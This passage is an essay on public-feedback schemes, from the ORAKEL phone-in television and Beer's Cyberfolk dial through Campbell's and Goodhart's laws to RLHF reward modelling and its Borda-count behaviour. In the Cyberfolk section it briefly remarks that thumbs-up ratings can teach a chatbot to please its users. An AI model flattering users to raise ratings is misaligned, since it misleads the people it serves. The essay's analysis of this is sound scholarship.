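Krauch was one of the heads of the Heidelberg Study Group for Systems Research, which advised the West German government on research planning and the effects of new technology. In 1967 he took part in an experiment at Berkeley, California, in which citizens rated a debate between politicians and experts as it went on, and a computer tallied their ratings. He called the television version ORAKEL, German for "oracle" and an acronym for "Organized Representative Articulation of Critical Development Gaps". The public broadcaster WDR showed it in 1971 and 1972, in cooperation with other stations.

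*Von Delphi zum ORAKEL* (Schauerte, 2019) describes how ORAKEL worked. Experts argued in the studio about a controversial subject. A panel of citizens, chosen as a cross-section of society, and a group of scientists could interrupt them. At intervals the argument stopped while viewers telephoned their answers to set questions. Students took the calls and punched the answers onto cards for a computer to count, and two analysts explained the results on air. The experts were then supposed to take the results into account and, if necessary, change the direction of their argument.

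The first season, on environmental protection, brought together representatives of industry and the state, a left-wing poet and a professor of medicine. Almost 3,000 calls came in during the broadcast. Some viewers who could not get through tried to reach the head of WDR personally or to force their way into the studio. About 80 per cent of participants thought ORAKEL could find out what viewers believed, and about 95 per cent wanted to take part again. About two-thirds wanted its results to count in political decisions.

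These figures are a poor guide to the rest of the audience. They leave out anyone who thought the programme silly, had no telephone or gave up because the line was engaged. A large number of replies does not correct for this, as the *Literary Digest* found in 1936. A more telling result is that about a third of the people who took the trouble to ring ORAKEL did not say they wanted it to influence policy.

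The second season, which began on 30 December 1971, was about television itself. It drew more than 6,000 calls on nine questions, though there may have been fewer callers, since a viewer could ring in each of the three calling periods. Krauch thought the audience felt less involved in this subject than in pollution. The producers had also dropped most of the scientists' contributions, despite his strong protest, because they thought the programme was already confusing enough.

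The equipment was makeshift. Questions appeared upside down, the card punches drowned out the speakers, and the presenter kept dropping an adhesive number 8. The analysts looked for differences between men and women and between social groups, and were disappointed to find none. The groups may have agreed, but the workers who phoned in may also not have been typical of workers in general. During the broadcasts, Krauch repeatedly pointed out that participation among poorer citizens was low.

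### What Krauch took from RAND and Habermas

In 1962 Krauch had visited the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked largely for the air force. He later borrowed from its Delphi method, a way of getting a joint estimate from experts who disagree. In the first Delphi experiment, in 1951, seven experts imagined they were Soviet planners choosing targets in the United States and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to reduce American arms production by a given factor.

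The organisers questioned the experts in five rounds and kept them apart. After each round, the experts received a summary of the results and arguments so far, sometimes with extra information, and could change their estimates. The lowest estimate rose from 50 bombs to 167 and the highest fell from 5,000 to 360, which reduced the ratio between them from 100 to about 2.

Keeping the experts apart stops a fluent talker from dominating, but their agreement is not necessarily accurate, because people who see that they are far from the group tend to move towards it, whether or not it is right. The number of bombs was also hard to check. Schauerte points out that the researchers never addressed why they had consulted four economists and only one physicist.

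In 1969 Nicholas Rescher of RAND suggested using the method to agree on "what to do" as well as on the facts. This makes the choice of members more important, because a group's agreement on a goal shows only what its members will accept, whereas later events may show that a forecast was mistaken.

ORAKEL kept Delphi's practice of collecting answers, summarising them and feeding the summary back. Delphi experts read one another's arguments and then reconsider, whereas ORAKEL relied mainly on the studio speakers to respond to callers' answers. Krauch also wanted those speakers to clash openly. He hoped computers would let many more people take part in a fuller exchange. In 1970 the mathematician Murray Turoff had run a Delphi exercise as a computer conference for the American president's emergency planning office. This format removed the weeks of delay between rounds. Krauch liked such conferences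 because people could stay at their desks, with their own papers, and join only the discussions that mattered to them.

His other influence was the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose name helped to attract people to the Heidelberg group. In Habermas's "pragmatic" model, scientists and politicians question each other's proposals in front of an informed public. Suppose a government wants cheap electricity. Engineers report that the cheapest power station would pollute a river, the government asks what a cleaner one would cost, and residents reply that they would pay more to keep the river clean. Habermas rejected both the "decisionist" view that politicians should choose goals and leave experts to find the means, and the technocratic view that the experts' findings settle what to do.

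ORAKEL put this kind of exchange on television, but in Habermas's account the public contributes by reasoning. The citizens' panel could do that, while the thousands of people who telephoned were mostly just counted. Each call had equal weight, whether the caller opposed lead in petrol because it harms children or had misheard the question.

Krauch thought that public criticism of the kind Habermas wanted could not resist manufactured opinion by itself. Following the poet Hans Magnus Enzensberger, he wanted people to be able to answer back through the media and influence what information the databases held.

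### The case against ORAKEL

Two prominent politicians, Katharina Focke of the Social Democrats and Hanna-Renate Laurien of the Christian Democrats, discussed what ORAKEL would mean for parliamentary democracy. In Schauerte's German text, they debate whether it is a danger or a benefit, but the English translation in Gómez-Venegas's *Frictions* (2023) describes both as critics of ORAKEL.

There was reason to worry, because callers to a television studio consider one question at a time and nobody can vote them out. A member of parliament answers to everyone in a constituency, including people who never call, and has to balance spending on rivers with spending on schools. A government could also present 3,000 calls as the will of the people when it liked the result and ignore them otherwise.

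An Austrian political scientist and television critic called ORAKEL a "prime example of smoke and mirrors" and argued that electronic data processing made the programme harder to understand, which widened the distance between television and its viewers. This is a fair criticism of any count that people cannot check. A viewer who sees "62 per cent" on a board cannot tell who rang, who chose the question or whether the students punched the right holes.

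Krauch proposed practical solutions to several of these problems. Better equipment would process the calls during the debate. People without telephones would have other ways to take part, and "social advocates" would help those who found it hard to put their problems into words.

In *Computer-Demokratie* (1972), he went much further, proposing a network of citizens' groups that would work on planning problems, linked by telephone, post and shared databases. The groups and outside experts would keep the databases up to date, and schools would teach children to take part in planning. People would have a say in defining problems as well as in rating solutions. They would also have to do far more, and the first to join would probably be those with the most schooling and free time.

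He was less clear about how the results should be used. He described a computer democracy as a state that decides its most important questions by direct vote, after thorough discussion on radio and television. But he also wrote that ORAKEL needed a minimum of shared interests and would soon reach its limits if anyone used it to distribute public or private money. He thought it worked best as a means of learning. This more modest view is easier to defend, but it excludes many of the decisions people most want to influence.

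By then Krauch's group was losing political support. Its project to analyse the work of the West German Chancellery had virtually failed in 1971. Other federal institutions later absorbed the group's departments, and Krauch's department went to a nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe. Gómez-Venegas's volume quotes the historian Andrea Brinckmann, who attributes the book's utopian character partly to Krauch's frustration that nearly 15 years of work had done little for citizens' participation in planning.

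### A dial in the living room

Beer started from the observation that a president on television can speak to millions of people at once, while their answers return slowly, through letters, parties and, in Chile, a presidential election every six years. Deutsch had described power as the ability to talk instead of listening, and television gave governments more of this power. Beer thought that slow responses were becoming dangerous in general, and his *Brain of the Firm* raises the possibility that institutions now take longer to act than the average interval between technological shocks.

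His remedy was the algedonic meter, named after his term for a signal that conveys pain or pleasure without the reasons for it. In a handwritten report described in Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, Beer explained how to build meters that could measure how happy Chileans were with their government at any given time. The writer Evgeny Morozov, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Project Cyberfolk*, describes a pointer that people could move between extreme unhappiness and complete bliss. The signals were to travel over the existing television networks.

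Suppose a minister goes on television to propose rationing beef. As she speaks, viewers turn their dials, and the system adds up the electrical signals and immediately shows the total to her and on the viewers' screens. If the total falls when she mentions ration cards, she learns of the problem while still on air, and the viewers know that she has seen it.

Beer did not want to ask people questions, because a questionnaire restricts them to the answers its author thought of. People can also use a dial without being able to read, and nobody has to spend weeks interpreting the replies. Avoiding questions was also consistent with his view of complex systems. According to Andrew Pickering's *The Cybernetic Brain*, Beer classed the economy, the brain and the company as "exceedingly complex", meaning that nobody could fully know or predict them.

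He thought one could still regulate such a system as a black box, by changing what goes in and watching what comes out without knowing what happens inside. In the same way, a government can learn that a televised speech has upset viewers without knowing why. This is a sensible way to detect trouble, but finding the cause takes further questions, just as a doctor who asks a patient to rate a pain from 0 to 10 then asks where it hurts.

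Beer had prototype meters built and tried them with small groups, but he never connected the nation's homes, and the coup of September 1973 ended any chance of doing so. Nobody knows how many people would have used the meters or how a minister would have responded to a low reading, so the arguments for and against Cyberfolk have to rest on its design.

### What the dial would have missed

The total may fall during the speech about beef because some viewers oppose rationing, some think the ration is too small, and others dislike the minister. These complaints call for different responses, but they all move the pointer the same way. Viewers also can't use the dial to suggest a better idea, so a butcher who knows that meat is rotting in a warehouse for lack of refrigerated trucks can only turn the dial down.

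This is a serious weakness under Ashby's law, on which Beer had built his theory, because a single number for a whole country has very little variety. Beer could reply that the number was only an alarm and that officials would find the cause in other ways, but they would then decide whom to ask and which explanation to believe, as they already did without the dials.

A reading taken during a speech also comes too early to measure the policy's effects. People may react badly to a tax that will pay for hospitals in five years, and well to flattery. A minister who watches the total will learn to say whatever raises it, much as thumbs-up ratings can teach a chatbot to please its users. If people could use their dials all day, they could also register the effects of policies, but the government could not tell which policy they were reacting to.

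Adding up the dial readings creates another difficulty. Suppose that during the speech 60 viewers move their pointers up from 5 to 6, while ten move theirs down from 8 to 0. The total falls by 20 points, although six times as many people liked what they heard as disliked it. This may be the right result if the ten stand to lose their livelihoods, but they may also just turn their dials further than other people do. Like the councillors' rankings of a clinic, a school and a road, dial readings do not measure strength of feeling on a common scale.

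The method also rewards exaggeration. A viewer who mildly approves can influence the total most by turning the dial all the way up. If everyone exaggerates like this, the dial records only whether viewers approve, not how strongly. A party could also tell its members to turn their dials down whenever an opponent spoke.

The risk of surveillance depends partly on the wiring. If the network adds up the signals before they reach the government, officials receive only a total, without names. But whoever runs the network could measure the signal from a single home, and people who suspected this would have good reason to report more contentment than they felt. In a frightened country, the reading might therefore be highest when people were least contented.

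In a passage about keeping a model of the public in a computer, quoted in shiftN's *Systems Library*, Beer admitted that a despotic government might misuse the information coming back from people, but he argued that no regulator can work without a model of whatever it regulates. This is a good reason to think a government needs some model of the public, but it does not show that the government should be the one to hold this particular model.

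Beer gave a more political answer in his lectures *Designing Freedom*. He warned that if people only grumbled about cybernetics, "someone malevolent" might seize it and use it against them, and he wanted the public to claim the new tools first. But his dial let people use the system without giving them control of it, and they would have needed some control to stop a malevolent government from taking it over.

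### Who asks, who may object and who must act

The two schemes gave the public somewhat different powers.

| | ORAKEL | Cyberfolk |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the topic | The programme makers | The government or the broadcaster |
| What a viewer at home can send | Mainly answers to set questions | The position of a pointer |
| Who can object with reasons | The experts and the citizens' panel | Nobody, through the dial |
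| Who sees the result | Everyone watching | Everyone watching |
| Who must act on it | Nobody | Nobody |

Whoever chooses the topic can strongly influence the result. A broadcaster could ask whether the beef ration should be 300 or 400 grams and never ask whether to ration beef at all. The broadcast would in effect supply a question, which could be loaded, even though Beer could say that his dial had none. A viewer who thought the subject was a distraction could only turn the dial down, which would look like disapproval of whatever the minister was saying at the time.

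ORAKEL was better in this respect, because a member of the citizens' panel could tell the experts on air that they were discussing the wrong thing. It was also less open to Blumer's complaint that polls treat society as a collection of separate individuals, since representatives of organised interests argued in the studio. But only a few citizens could take part in the studio. Everyone else could have chosen the problem only through Krauch's planning groups, which remained a proposal.

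Neither scheme obliged a minister to do anything. Publishing the result at once would have put some pressure on ministers, since one who ignored a terrible reading that the whole country had seen might be punished for it later, at an election or in parliament. The new channel would therefore have depended on these older institutions to make ministers respond.

Beer tended to see the slowness of those institutions as a fault. In an earlier design, the Liberty Machine, he wanted officials to act on information rather than authority, so that they could deal with a problem as soon as they knew about it. Medina objects in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* that Beer did not make clear how he distinguished bureaucracy from checks and balances, which may slow a government down but also prevent abuse. The same objection applies to Cyberfolk. If a court suspended a popular but unlawful measure, the dials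 would register the public's annoyance, and the court would look like another source of delay.

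## What measurement and aggregation leave out, 1973 to 2014

Beer and Krauch thought that governments heard from the public too slowly. Horst Rittel had worked with Krauch's group in Heidelberg before he moved to Berkeley. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), he and the urban planner Melvin Webber argued that there is no agreed way to state the problems of social policy. If they were right, a government often has no fixed error to measure and correct, however quickly it hears from the public.

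### Problems without a set point

Rittel and Webber called these problems "wicked", meaning tricky, and contrasted them with the "tame" problems of science and engineering. A chemist who analyses a compound knows what would count as an answer and when the work is finished. Officials who want to reduce poverty know neither. If they think poor people lack skills, they will pay for training and look at exam results. If they blame a weak regional economy, they will subsidise employers and count vacancies. Each way of stating the problem already implies a remedy and a measure of whether it worked.

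Planners also have little room to learn by trial and error. A city that builds a motorway through a neighbourhood cannot undo it and try a tunnel instead, because the residents have moved away and the city has spent the money. The effects continue for decades, so nobody can say when the results will be final.

But some problems are more wicked than others. During a cholera outbreak, people may quarrel about who is to blame, but nearly everyone wants fewer deaths, and officials can tell from a weekly count whether a new water supply is helping. Many wicked problems have parts like this, where people agree on the goal and can measure progress. Officials can feed hungry children without an agreed theory of poverty, though they may then mistake the part they can count for the whole problem.

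The American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed introducing reforms as experiments, as a practical way to learn from mistakes. Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, recommended that programmes with more applicants than places choose between them by lottery, which gives evaluators two comparable groups. He also wanted reformers to stress how serious a problem was without promising that their remedy would work, so that they could try another if it failed. Critics objected that reformers who admit doubt will get only half-hearted effort from others. Campbell still thought overpromising was ruining evaluations, because even good programmes fell short of their backers' claims. Evaluators can use his lottery to find out whether training raises wages, but somebody still has to decide whether wages are the right thing to measure.

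### Figures that decide careers

Campbell thought that even a well-designed experiment could fail because of the figures it relied on. He argued, in what is now known as Campbell's law, that the more a society uses a number to make decisions, the more people will try to corrupt that number, and the more their efforts will distort the activity it measures.

His examples include American police departments whose superiors judged them by their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solved. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick had found that officers could improve the rate by not recording a complaint, or by recording it only after they had solved the crime. If police solve 20 of 100 reported burglaries, the rate is 20 per cent. If officers leave 50 of the unsolved burglaries out of the records, the rate doubles to 40 per cent, although they have solved no more crimes.

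The pressure also affected sentencing. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, because each confession improved the clearance rate. Skolnick believed that burglars often confessed to crimes they had not committed. The system therefore rewarded burglars for a longer criminal record and gave the police less reason to look for the real culprits.

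In Texarkana, schools paid outside contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the pupils the answers to questions on the final test. They said in their defense that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. They may have read the agreement correctly, which shows the risk of defining a goal by its measure. Campbell thought such tests usefully indicated what pupils had learned as long as teachers were aiming at general competence.

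The economist Charles Goodhart, an adviser to the Bank of England, noticed something similar in monetary policy. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that when the authorities rely on a statistical pattern to control something, the pattern "will tend to collapse". In *Goodhart's Law* (2018), he recalled that he had meant this as a humorous throwaway line. Central banks had relied on stable relationships between measures of money and the rest of the economy. Goodhart accepted that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973 and 1974 would have weakened these relationships anyway, but he was struck that they seemed to break down most for the measures the authorities had chosen as targets. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper from 1986, reports research across several countries in which the targeted measure behaved differently from the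 others.

This can happen without anyone cheating. Suppose a central bank limits the growth of one kind of bank deposit because spending has always risen and fallen with it. Banks can offer a slightly different account that the limit doesn't cover, and savers can move their money there. The official measure then grows more slowly while people keep spending as before.

Both laws describe pressures, and neither shows that every measure must fail. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, and he thought the American census and cost-of-living index had stayed fairly free of corruption. But he thought this was true of the census because, until recently, hardly anyone had used it for political decisions. People in Chicago trusted the census and distrusted the voting figures, even though the voting figures had much more elaborate precautions against fraud. Campbell thought they were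 right, because votes had always decided who got jobs and money.

Campbell's remedies rely on people who have other sources of information and no stake in the figures. An outside evaluator exposed the cheating in Texarkana, and a teachers' union kept watch over a later experiment in Seattle. He also wanted evaluators to collect the opinions of staff, clients and neighbours, and to distrust any figures these contradicted until they understood why. He pointed out that laboratory meters often go wrong, and that scientists usually discover this from their general sense of what the meter should show. And he advised evaluators to judge policies rather than people, which would remove much of the motive for cheating. But a city sometimes has to judge people, as when it decides whether to keep its police chief, so it cannot always follow this advice.

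He expected opinion surveys to suffer in the same way once they influenced decisions. If residents knew that a survey would affect their local services, political organisations would campaign for particular answers and people would exaggerate their complaints.

### What an honest answer can mean

Even when everyone answers honestly, it may be unclear what the answers are evidence of. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, then complains that it is unfair when the second takes the large apple. The second asks which apple the first would have taken, and the first says the small one. The second replies that the first got the apple he would have chosen, so he has nothing to complain about.

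Sen rebuts this reply by distinguishing sympathy from commitment. A person acts from sympathy when someone else's welfare affects their own. If the first boy would have taken the small apple because he enjoys watching his friend eat the large one, he has lost nothing. A person acts from commitment when they do what they think is right even though another choice would leave them better off. If the boy would have taken the small apple out of good manners, he has a real grievance. An observer who recorded only his choice would infer the same preference in both cases.

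Sen considered sympathy partly egoistic, since the person who helps also feels better. *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* (Peacock, 2019) distinguishes sympathy that is only a feeling from sympathy that moves someone to act, and questions Sen's account of the second kind. Commitment is a bigger problem for the standard theory, because it breaks the link between what people choose and what is good for them.

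Sen complained that economists expected one ranking to represent a person's interests, welfare, moral judgements and actual behaviour. He called the imaginary person who fits this description a "rational fool". Real people can also rank their own rankings. A smoker may choose to smoke, for example, but wish she preferred not to.

A government that adds up preferences can mistake people's views about what is right for evidence of their own welfare. Suppose a woman without children votes for a new school instead of a tax cut because she thinks she owes it to other people's children. Her vote is good evidence of what she thinks the town should do. An official who treated it as evidence of how much the school would benefit her would misjudge her welfare, and therefore total welfare.

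Some philosophers, including Daniel Hausman, define a preference as a person's ranking of options after considering everything, including commitments. This definition is reasonable, and such a ranking may predict behaviour well. But anyone who adopts it can no longer assume that satisfying a person's preference benefits that person.

### Arguing before counting

Sen wanted richer information about preferences, while the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster asked why politics should take preferences as given. In *The Market and the Forum*, Elster (1986) thought that impossibility results such as Arrow's were not the decisive objection to social choice theory, because other problems would remain even if someone could measure how strongly people feel.

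One problem is that people may misreport their preferences to get a better result. Elster cites the finding that the only rules under which no one can gain by lying are unattractive, such as dictatorship or a rule that in effect draws a single ballot at random. A deeper problem is that people adapt their wishes to what they think they can have. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. A planner who respected the fox's preferences would see no loss in keeping the grapes from him, although he dislikes them only because he expects to go without them.

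Elster mainly objects that social choice theory confuses the market with the forum, where citizens discuss public business. Shoppers can please themselves to the extent that their purchases affect nobody else, but voters also choose for other people, who may fairly object to a decision based on spite or ignorance. Counting votes might stop neighbours from dumping rubbish in each other's gardens, but it will not stop them from leaving it to later generations, who have no vote.

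The alternative, which Elster takes from Habermas, is to let public argument change people's preferences before anyone counts them. A factory owner who opposes cleaning up the river because it would reduce his profits has to give a public meeting a reason that other people might accept, perhaps that the town would lose jobs. They can then ask him for the figures. Much of the argument depends on the psychological claim that people who keep appealing to the common good eventually start to care about it.

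Elster was largely sympathetic to this view but raised seven objections to it. If politics demands a lot of discussion, mostly privileged people will take part. Time also runs out, often soonest on the most important questions, and people who still disagree then have to vote. Discussion can therefore supplement counting preferences but never replace it.

Talking can also make a group's judgement worse. When people form their opinions separately, some of their mistakes may cancel out, but a group whose members reinforce each other's bias will share the same mistake. Elster said he would trust a democratic decision more if a minority had voted against it, because unanimity may come from conformity. He also doubted that the need to appeal to the common good removes self-interest. Any group can find an economic theory that makes its own gain look like the only route to general prosperity, and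 its members may sincerely believe the theory.

Elster wanted public argument that leads to a decision, not talk for its own sake. The Chartists, who campaigned for the vote in nineteenth-century Britain, gained self-respect from their movement, but only because they seriously hoped to win. Much then depends on the design of the meeting and the ballot. For example, a secret vote after the debate protects people who remain unconvinced but do not want to say so.

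### The forest and the tax register

Officials sometimes change what they govern so that they can measure it more easily. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), James C. Scott, a political scientist at Yale, calls this making a society legible. He uses the forests of eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony as a model of the process.

The rulers there wanted a steady income from timber. Villagers also took firewood, animal fodder and medicinal plants from the forest, but none of this appeared in the state's accounts. Foresters estimated the timber by working out how much wood a typical tree of each size contained and then counting the trees of each size. This was laborious in a wild forest, so they began to create forests whose trees were easier to count. They cleared the undergrowth and planted a single species, usually Norway spruce, in straight rows of same-age trees.

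The first planting grew well, and foresters in other countries copied the method. But that planting had benefited from soil that the old, mixed forest had built up. In later plantings the nutrient cycle broke down, and timber production fell by 20 to 30 per cent. The damage took about a century to become clear, too long for anyone to correct the policy by watching its results. Foresters later put up nesting boxes to replace the hollow trees where birds had lived.

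Scott argues that such plans fail because they leave out practical know-how, which people acquire by doing something in a particular place and often cannot put into words. Hayek had made a similar point about the "man on the spot", but Scott denied any affinity with him and counted large commercial firms among the institutions that simplify in this way.

Scott's critics can point to people whom simplification has protected, and Scott himself supplies some of the evidence. In France before the Revolution, lords who collected grain from peasants by the bushel could enlarge the bushel, so the peasants asked the king for one standard measure. In colonial Vietnam, the authorities taxed each village according to its presumed population. If the village did not pay in full, the police seized and auctioned whatever they could find, including furniture and water buffalo. A register of individual taxpayers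 would at least have let a family prove it had paid its share.

In Chicago, standard grades had helped grain elevator owners cheat farmers, while in France a standard bushel would have made cheating harder. The difference lies largely in who sets the standard and whether the people it affects can check it. Scott knew that legibility has benefits and described the state as "the ground of both our freedoms and our unfreedoms". In his account, the worst disasters also required an authoritarian government with great confidence in its plan and a public too weak to resist. Understanding Society's *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) therefore reads him as opposing authoritarian planning, not science.

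### Regulation by rating

By the 2010s, companies were using people's phones to collect ratings and locations continuously. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly wanted governments to learn from them. In *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation*, a chapter of the collection *Beyond Transparency* (2013), he proposed that laws should state goals, rights and limits, while regulators treat the detailed rules as programmers treat code and keep revising them. A regulator would need four things:

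- a deep understanding of the desired outcome;
- measurement in real time to show whether it is achieving that outcome;
- algorithms that make adjustments as new data arrive;
- a periodic check that the algorithms themselves are correct.

The first three resemble a thermostat's set point, sensor and controller. The fourth improves on a simple thermostat, which cannot detect that a nearby fireplace is distorting its readings.

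O'Reilly had a good case for more feedback in government. He had heard of a government job-search website for veterans that cost $5 million a year and had a couple of hundred users, or roughly $25,000 per user. Nobody routinely calculated this figure, and the contract was up for renewal. People can notice such waste without resolving deep disagreements about values.

His best example of successful regulation was the central bank. The choice is awkward because Goodhart's law came from central banks' attempts to steer by measures of the money supply. Many central banks later adopted targets for inflation itself, which is closer to what people care about. Their experience supports using feedback, but also shows that a clear and regularly published target can be the wrong one.

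O'Reilly also thought that passengers' ratings of drivers did more for the quality of taxi services than government rules did. Passengers can judge whether a driver is polite and the car is clean, but they are less able to judge the brakes and have little reason to consider the traffic that extra cars cause for everyone else. Once drivers can lose their jobs over low ratings, some passengers will give five stars out of kindness, and the company will learn less about the service from the ratings.

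In February 2014, the writer Tim McCormick put Rittel and Webber's argument to O'Reilly on Twitter, asking how anyone could have a deep understanding of the desired outcome when people's values conflict. O'Reilly answered that techniques that work better for some problems shouldn't be ignored because they can't solve every problem. This is a sound defence of the veterans' website example. McCormick then asked what the goal would be for housing policy in San Francisco, and O'Reilly gave no answer in the exchange that McCormick published. Tenants there may want lower rents while homeowners want higher prices, and live data on both would not determine which goal the policy should pursue.

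Other critics were more concerned about enforcement. O'Reilly imagined using GPS and cameras to fine drivers automatically for speeding. Naked Capitalism's *Algorithmic Regulation, "Code is Law," and the Case of Ferguson* (2014) asked how a driver could appeal against software whose code nobody outside the company can inspect. O'Reilly had partly anticipated this, since he wanted the data behind decisions to be open to audit and warned that officials might reuse it for other purposes. A driver fined automatically could still have a hearing before a judge, but none of his four requirements provides for one, and an audit of the whole system may come too late for a driver who has wrongly lost a licence.

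Evgeny Morozov placed the proposal in the history of cybernetics. In a *New Yorker* essay of October 2014, quoted in the P2P Foundation's *Open Data and the Future of Civic Innovation*, he called it "a far cry from Beer's socialist utopia" but thought it relied on the same principle of gathering as much relevant data as possible and analysing it in real time. He mocked the idea that one-star ratings from customers remove the need for a law against taxi drivers leaving sandwich wrappers on the back seat. A year earlier, in *MIT Technology Review*, he had argued that laws, markets and technologies would not curb the demand for data by themselves, and that politics was needed too. Medina's *Rethinking algorithmic regulation* (2015) also treats Cybersyn as an early case of O'Reilly's proposal.

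The comparison is fair, though O'Reilly did not want to abolish politics. He left the goals to legislators, and the ones he listed were safety, health, fairness and opportunity. Hardly anyone opposes these, but people disagree about what they require. A fair taxi service might mean cheap rides, a decent wage for drivers or cars that will go to poor neighbourhoods. If legislators wrote only "fairness" into the law and left the rest to ratings, passengers would in effect decide what the drivers deserve.

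## Human preference data as the voice of society, 2017 to 2026

In AI training, people's judgements came to define what a system should do as well as how well it did it, whereas passengers who rate taxi drivers judge a service whose purpose everybody already understands. Researchers first used these judgements to let one person teach a machine a task that is hard to describe. Within six years, some hoped that powerful institutions and powerful AI could use similar signals to learn what humanity wants.

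### One overseer and a backflip

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but it is hard to write a formula that measures how well a robot has scrambled an egg. A rough formula often leads to behavior that scores well but is useless. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead fitted the reward to a person's choices. The person watched pairs of clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each clip one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, typically in three to five seconds. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of these choices.

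The researchers wrote of "a human overseer", in the singular. The contractors who compared the clips worked from a one- or two-sentence description of the task. If two of them disagreed about which clip looked more like a backflip, it was reasonable to treat one choice as a mistake, and the researchers assumed a 10 per cent chance that any choice was random.

### From choices to scores

The reward comes from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every option a score, r, and assumes that the probability of someone choosing A over B is

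P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Only the difference between the scores matters. With equal scores, each option has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88 per cent. Chess ratings work in much the same way.

To fit a reward model, a computer starts with a neural network that gives each answer a more or less arbitrary score. For every recorded choice, it calculates a loss, −log P, where P is the probability that the current scores gave to the choice the person made. If the scores gave A an 88 per cent chance, the loss is 0.13 if the person chose A and 2.13 if they chose B. The computer keeps adjusting the network to reduce the total loss. If 75 out of 100 people choose A over B, the best fit scores A about 1.1 higher than B. Because the network calculates scores from the text, each choice also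 affects the scores of similar answers.

The developer then trains the language model, which researchers call the policy, to raise the average value of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)).

Here x is a request and y is an answer. π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability before this stage of training. The second term is the penalty for drifting, and β sets its strength. If training worked perfectly, the probability of each answer would be proportional to π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

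β matters a great deal when people disagree. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often, and 75 per cent of people prefer A. If β is 1, the trained model gives A three times as often as B, which matches the split in preferences. If β is 0.1, it gives A about 59,000 times as often, so the quarter who prefer B almost never see it. Halpern and colleagues call this kind of narrowing "preference collapse".

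### Forty contractors and the will of humanity

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who ranked four to nine answers at a time. Pairs of contractors agreed on about 73 per cent of comparisons. To save money, the researchers usually had only one contractor judge each comparison, so most of the data could not show where people disagreed.

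The researchers openly described whose preferences the model had learned. The contractors had passed a screening test that partly measured how often they agreed with the researchers, and they followed the researchers' written instructions. The requests came from OpenAI's customers, whom the company had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees. The researchers did not claim that any of these people were the right source of preferences. They also thought no single system could be trained to align with everybody's preferences at once.

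In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) made the more ambitious proposal that governments, companies and AI systems should all steer by a signal of the "will of humanity". They imagined a table with a row for every living person and a column for every statement about the future, such as one against harming animals unnecessarily. Each cell would record how well the statement fits what that person wants.

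By their calculation, if everyone alive contributed one statement and then spent a year responding to one every ten seconds, without sleeping, they would fill only 0.04 per cent of the table. Software would have to guess most of the rest, much as Simulmatics guessed how types of voter would react to an issue.

Konya and colleagues count an action as evidence of someone's will only if it is deliberate and voluntary, and if the person understands how it will affect the future. A vote in an election usually meets these conditions, but a paid choice between two chatbot answers hardly does, because annotators seldom know which model their choice will shape, or by how much. Konya and colleagues also admit that getting from the table to a single decision requires a rule for combining people's wishes. They do not choose one, though reward models already contain such a rule.

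### How the majority's favourite loses

Suppose people ask a chatbot whether their country should legalise assisted dying. Answer A gives an opinion, answer B sets out the arguments on both sides, and answer C refuses to discuss the subject. Sixty per cent of the annotators prefer A to B and B to C. The other 40 per cent prefer B to C and C to A. The annotators compare every pair equally often.

| Comparison | Share who choose the first answer | Share the fitted reward model predicts |
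|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

If A, B and C are each compared once with the other two, B wins 1.4 comparisons on average (0.4 + 1), A wins 1.2 and C wins 0.4. With A's score set to 0, the best fit gives B about 0.3 and C about −1.2. Training therefore favours B, although 60 per cent of people prefer A to B. Collecting more data would not change this. Scores that matched the first two rows exactly would make B and C equal, but everyone prefers B to C, so no scores can match every row.

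Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this happens in general. With enough comparisons and a separate score for each answer, the fitted scores rank the answers in the same order as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that ranks each option by the average share of comparisons it wins. This order is the same as under the points system that violated Arrow's third condition, with two points for a first choice and one for a second, and here the totals match too.

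The proof starts at the best fit, where moving any one answer's score up or down no longer reduces the loss. This requires each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, to equal its actual average win rate. In the table, the model predicts that B will win 58 per cent of the time against A and 82 per cent against C, which adds up to 1.4, the same total as B's actual win rates. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the order of the scores must match the order of the wins. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

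B may well be the better answer, since nobody ranks it last and 40 per cent of people rank A last. The Borda count tends to favour compromises like B, and its critics complain that bland options beat distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. The comparisons, like any ballot that only ranks options, cannot show which answer does more good.

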